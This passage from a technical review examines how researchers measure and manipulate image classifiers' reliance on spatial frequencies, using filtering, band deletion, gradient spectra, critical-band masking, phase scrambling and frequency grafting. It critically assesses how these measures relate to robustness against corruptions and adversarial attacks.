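To test the frequency account, researchers have to measure a network's sensitivity to frequencies separately from its errors on corrupted pictures. If the only evidence that a network relies on fine detail is that noise harms it, that reliance can't explain the harm. The Fourier heat map is one separate measure. Researchers also filter the test pictures, delete one band of frequencies at a time, use the network's gradients, or cover a band with noise. They call any of these results the network's frequency reliance or frequency bias, but two measures can give different results for the same kind of training.

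### Accuracy on filtered pictures

The most direct measure is to filter the test pictures and count how many the network still gets right. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, keep a centred square of the spectrum that is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% as wide as the whole. They divide the accuracy on each filtered set by the accuracy on clean pictures and average the four ratios:

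$$R_{\text{low}}=\frac14\sum_{c}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{pictures low-passed at }c)}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{clean pictures})}$$

High-pass filters give $R_{\text{high}}$ in the same way. The percentages refer to width, so the 30% square contains only 9% of the waves. Dividing by clean accuracy keeps a network from scoring high on everything just because it is a better classifier. But if two networks do equally well on filtered pictures, the one that does worse on clean pictures gets the higher score.

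In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) tested ResNet-50 networks on low-pass filtered images from CIFAR-10 and from 25 ImageNet classes. The radius is the highest frequency the filter lets through, so a smaller radius means a blurrier image. The numbers are accuracy percentages.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 | ImageNet, clean | Radius 37 | Radius 20 |
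|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 54.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5 | 84.4 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 84.8 | 74.6 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 54.3 |

On the blurriest CIFAR-10 pictures, the adversarially trained network kept 83% of its clean accuracy, while the other two kept about 20%. The noise-trained network's result is surprising because Gaussian-noise training and adversarial training had produced similar heat maps in Yin and colleagues' experiments, though the two groups trained their own networks, with similar but not identical noise. A heat map shows whether a network tolerates added high frequencies, while filtered accuracy shows whether it can classify pictures without the high frequencies they already contain. Training with noise apparently makes a network tolerate the added frequencies while it still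 relies on those already in the picture. On ImageNet, adversarial training gave no advantage on the blurriest pictures, which fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that its effects on frequency depend on the dataset.

A low score on filtered pictures doesn't prove that the network used the missing frequencies. A standard network has never been trained on heavily filtered pictures, so it may fail because they differ from its training pictures. High-pass pictures are also very faint, and even the best of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks classified only 9% of them correctly on average.

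### Removing one band at a time

A gentler test removes only one frequency band at a time. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang divided the spectrum into rings and measured how much accuracy fell when they deleted each one. They gave each ring an equal share of the energy, 10% for larger pictures and 20% for small ones, but calculated energy by adding up amplitudes instead of squared amplitudes. By Parseval's theorem, if the rings had equal sums of squared amplitudes, deleting any one of them would change the picture by the same mean squared amount. On the larger pictures, deleting a high-frequency ring changed the picture much less than deleting a low-frequency one.

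Abello and colleagues' result therefore depends on how they measure a ring's importance. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, deleting a middle or high ring reduced accuracy the most. On faces and on ImageNet animals, deleting a low ring did. But when they divided the loss of accuracy by the mean squared change to the picture, middle and high rings mattered most in every dataset. The undivided loss suits a corruption that removes a whole band, while the divided loss suits an attacker who may change the picture only a little. The choice of network (VGG, ResNet or DenseNet) changed the size of the losses but hardly changed which rings mattered.

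The same idea works for single frequencies. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, call their version Occluded Frequency, although it has nothing to do with hidden objects. For frequency $i$ and class $c$ it is

$$O_i=f^c(x)-f^c(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the picture without frequency $i$, and $f^c$ is the network's raw score for the class. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the large values of $O_i$ towards low frequencies.

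Deleting frequencies one by one can miss those that matter jointly. Suppose either of two waves is enough to recognise a zebra's stripes. Deleting only one then changes nothing, so both look unimportant. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore search for small sets of frequencies that are enough on their own to recognise a class. They cut the spectrum into large patches, keep a random 60%, and test how well the network recognises the class from what is left. They do this for many random choices, then repeat the process with smaller patches inside the best sets. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum remains for each class.

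For some ImageNet classes, this 5% was enough for both convolutional networks and transformers to achieve a high rate of correct answers. These frequency shortcuts mostly correspond to textures. They helped on altered test sets that preserve texture and hurt on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects, so whether a model that relies on them appears robust can depend on the benchmark.

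Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, found small sets of frequencies by giving every frequency an adjustable weight and shrinking the weights as far as they could without changing the network's loss. The resulting images looked like textures and people could not recognise them, but the network's accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training shifted the weights towards low frequencies, more in some directions than in others. Measures that average over all directions at each frequency can't detect such differences, for example between horizontal and vertical stripes.

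Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, ranked the frequencies of each picture separately. Keeping the top 8% was enough to preserve a vision transformer's decision on 80% of ImageNet pictures. They argue that frequencies suit deletion tests better than pixels do, because setting a pixel to zero adds a pulse that cancels the old value, while setting a Fourier coefficient to zero truly removes it. Mathematically, though, deleting a coefficient also amounts to adding a wave that cancels the old one. The two operations differ in where the change ends up, since deleting one wave changes pixels all over the picture and blanking one pixel changes every frequency.

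### Gradients and attacks

Deleting a frequency can be a large change. Krishnamachari and colleagues measure the response to very small ones. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, and take its Fourier transform. They then add up the squared amplitudes at each distance $k$ from the centre of the spectrum and divide by the total, leaving out the average brightness:

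$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}\big|\mathcal F(\nabla_x L)_{u,v}\big|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}\big|\mathcal F(\nabla_x L)_{u,v}\big|^2}$$

Here $r(u,v)$ is the distance of the frequency $(u,v)$ from the centre. The method works because the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths and angles. By the chain rule, transforming the gradient then gives the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients. One gradient per picture therefore covers all frequencies, whereas a heat map needs a separate test for each one.

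On average over 1,000 pictures, standard CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and standard house-number networks to low ones. Tests with single added waves gave similar results. Standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially those in the middle. Adversarial training moved the sensitivity to low frequencies on all three datasets, but Gaussian-noise training moved it only slightly.

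This measure leaves out the overall strength of the response. Because $P_k$ is a share, a network that reacts half as strongly to every frequency keeps the same profile, although it should be more robust. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and thick fog is a large change. Wang, Yang and colleagues chose deletion over gradients because tiny changes to a picture can lead gradient methods to contradictory explanations.

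The measure also ignores location, which matters for occlusion. For example, a network that receives four numbers and outputs the first has the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0), which has the same amplitude at every frequency. A network that outputs the third number has the gradient (0, 0, 1, 0), which has the same amplitudes. Their frequency profiles are therefore identical, but hiding the first number ruins the first network's output and doesn't affect the second's.

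Attacks offer a related measure, because common attacks follow the gradient. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, used the spectrum of successful adversarial perturbations to infer which frequencies a network relies on. They compared eleven networks, seven of which were trained to match activity recorded in areas of the human visual cortex. The table shows the rank correlation between a network's robustness to attacks and the share of perturbation energy in a given frequency band. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

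| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The sign changes more than once along the spectrum, so a single score comparing low and high frequencies would miss most of this pattern. However, the measures of reliance and robustness both come from attacks, so they aren't fully independent. Training networks towards the promising bands mostly failed to reproduce the gains, as the next section describes.

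### Critical-band masking

The band from 28 to 56 cycles comes from research on human vision. Critical-band masking, a method first developed for hearing, finds the frequencies that people need by covering each band with noise in turn. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to 14 people and 76 networks, who all sorted ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. It has four steps:

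1. Turn the pictures grey and reduce their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise doesn't push pixels beyond black or white.
2. Add Gaussian noise filtered to a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is double its lowest. There are seven bands, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and four strengths of noise.
3. For each band, find the strength of noise at which accuracy falls to 50%. The weaker the noise needed, the more sensitive the person or network is to that band.
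4. Fit a bell curve to the seven sensitivities. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ octaves, its width at half height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$, or about $2.35\sigma$.

The human curve was 1.00 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image. People seem to use about the same narrow band for objects as for letters and simple stripes. The networks' curves were wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies well above or below the human band therefore impairs recognition in networks but not in people.

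The difference is large, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The figure of 1.00 comes from a curve fitted to the average of all participants. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person and averaged the widths, they got 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. The network thresholds are also coarse. Each can take only five values, so many networks received the same curve. Of the 88 networks, 12 could not be tested because they scored below 50% even without noise. An appendix lists the ResNet-50 with the 5.98-octave band among those 12.

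Masking measures how strongly noise in a frequency band disrupts recognition, which may differ from how useful the band is. A network could get no information from a band and still make errors when noise is added there. Subramanian and colleagues point out that masking and filtering give different results even in people.

### What the band predicts

Subramanian and colleagues then asked whether the width, centre and peak of the band predict shape bias, a measure Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the outline when a picture has conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. It is close to 1 for people and 0.1 to 0.2 for most of the networks. Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the variance between networks, and the three properties together explained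 51%.

For robustness to attacks, they found no such pattern across all networks. It appeared only among the adversarially trained networks, where the three properties explained 66% of the variance. These were all ResNet-50s that differed in the strength of the attacks used in training. The 66% comes from only seven to ten networks, depending on whether the untestable ones count. With so few, even three random numbers per network would explain a third to a half of the variance on average. However, the relations with width and peak sensitivity were each statistically significant on their own.

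People have narrow bands and resist these attacks, but among the adversarially trained networks, *wider* bands went with more robustness. This complicates the idea of making networks robust by making them more human. The link between bandwidth and robustness also disappeared when Subramanian and colleagues replaced their attack with a more commonly used one, less than a sixth as large. They suggest that even light adversarial training protects against the weaker attack, so the networks differ little in robustness. They still propose narrowing networks' bands to make them more robust, but note that experiments would have to show whether the relation is causal.

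The result for shape bias depends on what the conflicting pictures measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the "texture" in these pictures includes colours and pieces of outline, and fills the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A network might also follow texture in these pictures because texture is more conspicuous there, but still depend mostly on shape in ordinary pictures.

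Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe and 76% for people. They conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape.

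However, the smoothing left about half of the high-frequency energy in place, so the experiment doesn't prove that texture is unimportant. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces. But the experiment shows that a low shape-bias score isn't enough to conclude that a network ignores shape. The 51% is therefore best read as a relation between noise sensitivity and answers to one unusual set of pictures.

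### Forty-eight networks of the same design

The 76 networks studied by Subramanian and colleagues varied in design, which could affect both frequency reliance and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper removed this complication by comparing 48 networks of the same design, ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet. Their training methods differed, and included picture alterations, adversarial attacks, contrastive learning (learning to match different views of the same picture) and modern training recipes. They were tested on four groups of benchmarks: ordinary photographs; corrupted and unusually difficult photographs; drawings and other changes of style; and adversarial attacks.

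Across all 48 networks, greater reliance on low frequencies correlated with greater robustness to adversarial attacks, but had no meaningful correlation with robustness in the other three groups. Reliance on high frequencies had a moderate to strong positive correlation with robustness in those three groups and a negative one with robustness to attacks. This contradicts the common advice to steer networks towards low frequencies for general robustness.

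But the overall result for low frequencies hides different patterns within the pool:

| | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted and difficult | Changed style | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 networks | None | None | None | Positive |
| Without adversarial training | None | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Adversarially trained only | Negative | Negative | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |

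Pooling two groups can hide, create or reverse a correlation. Suppose three ordinary networks have low-frequency scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and classify 40%, 45% and 50% of corrupted pictures correctly. Three adversarially trained networks have scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and classify 25%, 30% and 35% correctly. The rank correlation between score and accuracy is 1 within each group but −0.54 across all six networks, because adversarial training both raises the low-frequency score and lowers accuracy. If every network within a group had the same accuracy, the pooled correlation would still be negative, entirely because of the difference between the groups.

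Something like this probably contributes to the high-frequency result. Adversarially trained networks classify almost no high-passed pictures, and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so these networks sit at one end of the chart. Gavrikov and Keuper call the correlation slightly deceptive because performance rises steeply as soon as a network can classify a few high-passed pictures, then levels off or even falls.

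Whether to pool networks trained in different ways depends on the claim being tested. If robustness depended only on frequency reliance, how a network acquired that reliance wouldn't matter, and the correlation should hold across the whole pool. The pooled correlation does not hold, so predicting robustness from low-frequency reliance also requires knowing how the network was trained.

However, these averages can't test the frequency account's more specific prediction that a network that relies on low frequencies will do better under noise and worse under fog. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over 19 corruptions and then over three benchmarks, so gains on noise and losses on fog would partly cancel. The account might therefore lead us to expect a weak correlation with the average. Their results count against the idea that one kind of reliance is better for all corruptions, but they leave open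 whether reliance predicts *which* corruptions harm a network. Testing that would require separate correlations for each corruption.

They also repeated the masking test with three changes. They used all 50,000 validation pictures for each kind of noise instead of about 30, used all 1,000 classes instead of 16 categories, and divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on low-contrast pictures without noise. The last change matters because adversarially trained networks do badly at low contrast. A network whose accuracy starts just above 50% needs very little noise in any band to fall below it, so its band looks wide.

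With these changes, adversarially trained networks clustered at the narrow end, the reverse of what Subramanian and colleagues had found. Narrower bands were associated with greater robustness to attacks but lower accuracy on ordinary and corrupted pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper summarise these results the other way round at the end of the same passage, so the direction of these relationships is somewhat uncertain. The centre of the band was not predictive. At least part of the earlier finding that adversarial training widens the band may therefore come from how the test handles low contrast.

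Gavrikov and Keuper caution that patterns among their adversarially trained networks may not hold more widely, because those networks shared all settings except the attack. They can neither prove nor rule out a causal relation. They also worry that relying on high frequencies helps only because of shortcuts in the datasets, though they think it unlikely that so many different benchmarks share the same shortcuts.

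Shape bias is also not a substitute for measuring frequency reliance. The two had a correlation of 0.66, with clear exceptions. A network trained on pictures with scrambled textures had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency score of 0.56. The standard network had a shape bias of only 0.21 but a higher low-frequency score of 0.63.

### Frequencies inside the network

All the measures so far change or analyse the input. Feature maps, the grids of numbers produced by layers inside an image network, also have frequencies. Kashyap (2026), in *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, low-passed these maps in trained networks that outline polyps or skin lesions. The Dice score for these outlines is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

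The filter kept only the lowest quarter of the frequency range. The table shows the relative drop in Dice score for a convolutional network, a transformer, and a state-space model, which processes the image as a sequence and updates a running summary.

| | Convolutional | State-space | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, feature maps filtered | 100% | 73.2% | 30.9% |
| Polyps, input filtered | 20.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
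| Skin lesions, feature maps filtered | 9.4% | 10.3% | 0.6% |

On polyps, filtering inside the network did far more damage than filtering the input by the same nominal amount. In the convolutional network, filtering just one stage lowered Dice by 0.54 from a starting value of 0.96, much more than filtering the input did. Damage building up over many filtered stages therefore cannot fully explain the difference in that network.

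Another reason is that networks create new frequencies. Karantzas and colleagues explain that any nonlinear step does this. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which turns the slow wave (2, 0, −2, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), a signal that contains every frequency equally. A blurred picture can therefore still produce feature maps with many high frequencies, and deleting those frequencies from the maps is not the same as deleting fine detail from the picture. The convolutional network's Dice score of exactly zero on polyps suggests that its computation broke down altogether.

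Kashyap also trained the state-space model with Fourier augmentation, which alters the frequencies of the training images. The loss from filtering the input fell from 6.2% to 1.1%, but the loss from filtering the feature maps stayed at 73.2%. A model can therefore become robust to missing frequencies in its input without becoming less dependent on high frequencies in its feature maps.

Networks whose feature maps naturally contained more high-frequency energy were more robust to filtering on polyp images. That comparison included only three networks, and the order didn't fully hold for skin lesions. Kashyap trained each network with a single random seed, so we don't know how much the performance losses would vary between training runs. The difference between the polyp and skin lesion results is also hard to interpret, because the convolutional network received differently scaled pixel values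 for the two datasets and the state-space model used a different implementation for each.

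## Changing frequencies on purpose, in training and in images

The frequencies a network relies on can correlate with its robustness without causing it, because whatever makes the network robust may also change which frequencies it uses. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change this reliance on purpose and see whether robustness changes too. They have tried this for adversarial attacks and for common corruptions, which need separate treatment because a change that helps against attacks may do nothing against corruptions such as fog.

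### Networks guided by brain activity

The closest match between frequencies and adversarial robustness comes from Shao and colleagues, who studied networks trained with neural guidance. A guided network learns to classify pictures and to make the activity in its second-to-last layer resemble brain activity scanned while people looked at photographs. Each of seven networks was guided by a different area of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas people use to recognise objects. Networks guided by areas late in the chain withstood attacks better than those guided by early ones. Guidance by random signals, or by brain responses to the wrong pictures, gave no such benefit, so the gain doesn't come merely from having a second training goal.

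In the networks from the previous section, robustness closely tracked reliance on frequencies from 28 to 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98) and on those below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

These numbers come from comparing only ten networks with an unguided one, and the spectra come from a single training run of each. Reliance is measured as each band's share of the perturbations' energy, and the shares must add up to 100%. If a network becomes less sensitive to the finest detail, the other bands' shares rise even if its sensitivity there hasn't changed. All seven guided networks had a smaller share in the finest octave than the unguided network, so part of the rise in the other bands may come from how the shares are calculated.

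### Training with scrambled phases

Shao and colleagues tried to make a network rely on one frequency band by deleting the other frequencies from some of its training pictures. The remaining pictures still contained those frequencies, so the network could keep using them. The shifts in reliance were small or fell partly outside the intended band, and robustness didn't improve.

They therefore kept every frequency at full strength and scrambled the phases outside the chosen band. The scrambled waves are still in the picture, but their positions no longer reveal anything about the object, so a network that depends on them makes mistakes. For a coefficient with phase $\phi$, the new phase is the angle of a blend:

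$$\phi'=\angle\big(M\,e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

Here $\phi_r$ is a random phase, and $M$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each frequency. Frequencies with $M=1$ keep their original phase, and those with $M=0$ get the random one. The inverse transform then rebuilds the image with its original amplitudes.

The list 6, 2, 2, 2 from the first section shows the effect. Its fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has only two possible phases, so scrambling either leaves it alone or turns it upside down. Turning it upside down changes the list to 4, 4, 0, 4. The amplitudes and the slow wave are unchanged, but the list now has one low value in third place instead of one high value at the start.

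Shao and colleagues trained small networks (ResNet-18) from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, five times for each condition. In most conditions, they scrambled 30% of the training pictures in the weak version and 50% in the strong version. They then attacked the networks on unscrambled pictures at seven strengths. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength.

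| Frequencies with intact phases | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Middle band (28–56 cycles) | Lower, and lower still in the strong version |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, fading out through the middle band | Similar or slightly higher |
| Middle band in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Everything except the middle band | Lower |
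| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The experiment failed even though the networks trained on the middle band did shift their reliance to it. The last two rows of the table test whether a band is necessary. Losing the middle band did some harm, but losing the lowest frequencies did more, so the middle band has no special role in keeping a network robust.

To compare the low-frequency networks fairly with the guided ones, Shao and colleagues retrained two of them from pretrained weights, as the guided networks had been. One learned from pictures in which only frequencies below 3.5 cycles were intact. It shifted its reliance toward low frequencies about twice as far as the guided networks did, but was no more robust than any of them. The other learned from pictures that kept low frequencies of varying width. It shifted up to four times as far, but was only as robust as the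 network guided by an area called LO, which had hardly shifted. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, a larger shift should have produced a larger gain in robustness.

I would put more weight on this comparison than on the failure of the middle band, which is less surprising than it looks. The measure of reliance also measures where attacks succeed, and training a network to depend on one narrow band makes that band a good target. In the guided networks, a larger share in that band may instead mean only that attacks on finer detail had become less effective. The area under the curve is also an imprecise score, because it falls when a network gets worse at classifying pictures in general, not only when attacks become more effective.

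### The geometric alternative

If frequencies don't explain the guided networks' robustness, something else in the brain data must. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a network arranges pictures internally. The activities a picture produces in a layer define a point in a space with many dimensions, and all views of a dog form a cloud of points. If the clouds for different classes are compact and flat boundaries can separate them, a small change to a picture is less likely to move its point across a boundary. Features that stay stable as an object moves or turns would help form such clouds. Many of those features happen to lie at low and middle frequencies, so the frequency shift would be a by-product.

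They compared how the networks and the brain represented 1,000 pictures. They measured the distance between every pair of pictures in a network's second-to-last layer and in one person's brain responses, then correlated the two sets of distances. Most of the networks trained on scrambled phases were no more brain-like than the ordinary network. One strongly low-frequency network matched two of the three brain areas tested slightly better than the ordinary network did, but much less well than the guided networks did.

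This fits the geometric explanation but doesn't test it, because Shao and colleagues didn't change the geometry while holding frequencies fixed. They rely instead on their earlier study, in which imposing only the rough geometry of the brain responses broadly reproduced the robustness gains. Describing the clouds as "compact and well separated" may also just restate the robustness it is supposed to explain, unless the description can predict which attacks will fail.

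The design is also limited to one type of convolutional network and a small set of classes. It changes frequency preferences only through the training pictures, while in the brain they may arise from the wiring, with neighbouring cells tuned to different frequencies. Another group reported that a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network improves adversarial robustness. This may not contradict the result, because the filter also alters the gradients that the attacker follows, so the attack may have become weaker without the network becoming more robust. Shao and colleagues tested no common corruptions, so their result doesn't show whether relying on low frequencies protects a network against noise.

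### Pictures that only the robust network gets right

Frequencies can also be changed in the test pictures, with the networks left as they are. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, did this with ordinary ImageNet pictures, without any attack or corruption. They used an adversarially trained network only for comparison. By checking which of two ResNet-50 networks classified each picture correctly, they sorted the 50,000 validation pictures into four sets:

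| Set | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 |

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean pictures overall, so the jammed set is surprising. Zhang and colleagues propose that some fine detail in these pictures, which they call a natural jammer, misleads the standard network. The usual view is that networks use fine detail because it helps them on clean pictures, and the spurious set fits that view.

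They then removed high frequencies with a low-pass filter. At a radius of 50, which keeps about 16% of the waves, the standard network classified 31.8% of the jammed pictures correctly, up from zero, and still classified 85.1% of the common pictures correctly. At a radius of 30, its accuracy on the spurious pictures was 23.7%, down from 100% without the filter.

The filter is not a remedy, because it recovered about 680 jammed pictures but lost about 4,900 common ones. It also left 68% of the jammed pictures misclassified, so removing the fine detail was not enough for most of them.

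The starting points of 0% and 100% exaggerate the contrast between the sets. Zhang and colleagues chose the jammed pictures because the standard network got them wrong, so any change to them can only raise its accuracy. When the network is nearly undecided about a picture, any disturbance will often flip its answer. Their cropping experiment suggests that this matters. When they cut 2% off the edges and enlarged the rest to full size, 738 of the 2,140 jammed pictures left the set and 873 others entered it. The crop removed hardly any fine detail, yet the share of pictures that left the set was about the same as the share the filter had recovered. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because a picture also leaves the set if the adversarially trained network starts getting it wrong. A good control would be to filter the uninformative pictures too and see how many the standard network recovers.

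Which pictures are jammed also depends heavily on the network. Across 17 adversarially trained networks of several designs, between 3% and 5% of the pictures were jammed, but the sets for different designs typically shared less than 15% of their combined pictures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jamming is a stable property of how networks fit the data, and that small changes to the pictures only change which ones are jammed. A simpler reading is that any two imperfect classifiers disagree on a few percent of pictures near their boundaries, and a small crop changes which pictures those are.

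### Grafting fine detail onto another picture

Fine detail might mislead the network wherever it appears, like a universal adversarial pattern, or only in its own picture. To find out, Zhang and colleagues combined the low frequencies of a common picture $x_c$ with the high frequencies of a jammed picture $x_j$:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_r\,\mathcal F(x_c)+(1-M_r)\,\mathcal F(x_j)\big)$$

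Frequency grafting uses a mask $M_r$, which is 1 inside a radius of 50 and 0 outside it, to combine a jammed picture's high frequencies with another picture's low frequencies. If the fine detail were misleading in itself, the network should often give this hybrid the same wrong label as the jammed picture. It did so for only 0.17% of random pairs. When a jammed picture's high frequencies were put back onto its own low frequencies, the network repeated its wrong answer in 99.9% of cases.

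The 99.9% figure is close to a tautology, so the gap between it and 0.17% is weaker evidence than it looks. If both pictures in the formula are the same, the two halves add up to the original picture, and the network gives its original answer because it receives its original input. The missing 0.1% presumably comes from rounding. The test confirms that the software takes pictures apart and reassembles them properly, but it can't show that the match between high and low frequencies causes the error.

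The 0.17% is informative, but it needs a comparison. Both networks had classified the host pictures correctly, and the standard network usually still recognises such pictures from their low frequencies alone. With 1,000 classes, a random wrong label would match about 0.1% of the time. Perhaps fine detail beyond a radius of 50 hardly ever transfers its label to a new picture, whether it comes from a jammed picture or an ordinary one. Grafting detail from one ordinary picture onto another would have tested this.

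Zhang and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence for "spectral-spatial locking", meaning that high frequencies mislead the network only when they line up exactly with particular structures in the picture. Part of this claim is justified. Filtering is an intervention, and removing the high frequencies did change the network's answer in the recovered pictures. Grafting shows that the high frequencies of a jammed picture don't produce its wrong label by themselves. So a network's answer depends on frequencies in combination, and a list of the frequencies present isn't enough to predict the error.

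But the exact alignment is still a guess. Moving fine detail to another picture changes the object, the background and the colours as well as the detail's position relative to the object. A test of position alone would keep the jammed picture and shift only its high frequencies by a few pixels, which leaves all amplitudes unchanged. If this removed the wrong answer more often than shifting the whole picture by the same distance, alignment would be a good explanation. Cropping and enlarging doesn't isolate position this way because it moves all frequencies together. Painting over a 2% border also helps, so the misleading material may sometimes just be near the edge.

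### Imposing a frequency preference against common corruptions

For common corruptions, direct intervention gives a result closer to the frequency account. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) added a term to the training loss that raised the proportion of low frequencies in the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. On four image datasets, favouring low frequencies could improve accuracy under high-frequency corruptions but reduce it under low-frequency ones, and favouring high frequencies could do the reverse. This is the trade-off that Yin and colleagues described. Because the experiment changed the network's sensitivity directly, it is better evidence that frequency bias plays a causal role than any correlation between finished networks. Favouring low frequencies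 also helped against adversarial perturbations, which agrees with the modest gains that Shao and colleagues found.

Changing the training pictures achieves the same effect less reliably, as the fog-noise test suggested. The vision transformer described earlier, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained first on shrunken pictures, did slightly better under fog and contrast and slightly worse under noise. They conclude that starting with low frequencies gave the network a preference for *high* ones. They may be right, but they infer the preference mainly from those results, so it can't also explain them.

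Adding patches of noise in the final quarter raised average accuracy over 19 corruptions from 46.8% to 52.9%. About 85% of this gain came from the four noise corruptions, while accuracy on the other 15 rose by 1.1 points on average. On the full ImageNet dataset, the method did not improve accuracy on corrupted pictures, and it lowered accuracy on clean ones from 77.8% to 76.2%.

### Weak waves and fast waves

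Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, also started training with poor pictures and gradually improved them, to imitate a child's developing eyesight. The first pictures were blurred, nearly colourless and low in detail. To mimic an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast, the researchers set every Fourier coefficient below a threshold to zero, and lowered the threshold as the simulated child grew up.

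At the highest severities of noise, blur and bad weather, the resulting network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one. Against the strongest projected-gradient attack tested, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. The results for random noise belong with the corruptions, although Lu and colleagues count it among "black-box attacks", because nobody optimises random noise against a network. On clean pictures from one large dataset, the version with these gains was 4.3 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained network, while a milder version was 2 points more accurate.

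They then trained networks with only one of the three changes. Blur helped mostly with blurred and JPEG-compressed pictures and did little against noise or weather. The threshold improved robustness to most corruptions and to attacks. Blur's small effect on robustness to noise is hard to reconcile with the frequency account, because noise changes mostly high frequencies and a network trained on blurred pictures should depend on them less.

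This may be because blur weakens all fast waves, while the threshold removes weak waves at any frequency and keeps the strong ones, including those that make up a sharp outline. The two operations overlap because most fast waves in photographs are weak. The strength of a wave within its own picture seems to matter here as well as its frequency. But blur and threshold may also differ in how much of the picture they remove and for how long, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the kind of wave removed.

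### Combining two specialised networks

If pushing a network towards either end of the frequency spectrum makes it worse at the other, one could train two networks and average their predictions. Saikia and colleagues did this in 2021. Both networks started with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training picture. They then fine-tuned one network on Gaussian noise and blur, and the other on contrast changes.

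The network for high-frequency corruptions also received a smoothness penalty on the output of its first layer. This penalty, the total variation, adds up the differences between each value $a_{r,c}$, in row $r$ and column $c$, and its neighbours to the right and below:

$$\mathrm{TV}(a)=\sum_{r,c}\big(|a_{r,c}-a_{r,c+1}|+|a_{r,c}-a_{r+1,c}|\big)$$

In one dimension, the list 2, 4, 2, 4 has a total variation of 6, while 2, 2, 4, 4 has only 2. The penalty therefore discourages rapid back-and-forth changes but allows a single sharp edge, which a low-pass filter would blur. In a single network, the penalty lowered the average error on corrupted pictures from 40.9% to 35.9%. However, it raised the error on clean pictures from 11.8% to 14.8% and made results worse under fog, brightness and contrast corruptions.

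Averaging two networks usually helps even if they are alike, so the fair comparison is with other pairs. The figures are for 100 ImageNet classes.

| The two networks | Clean error | Average error under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
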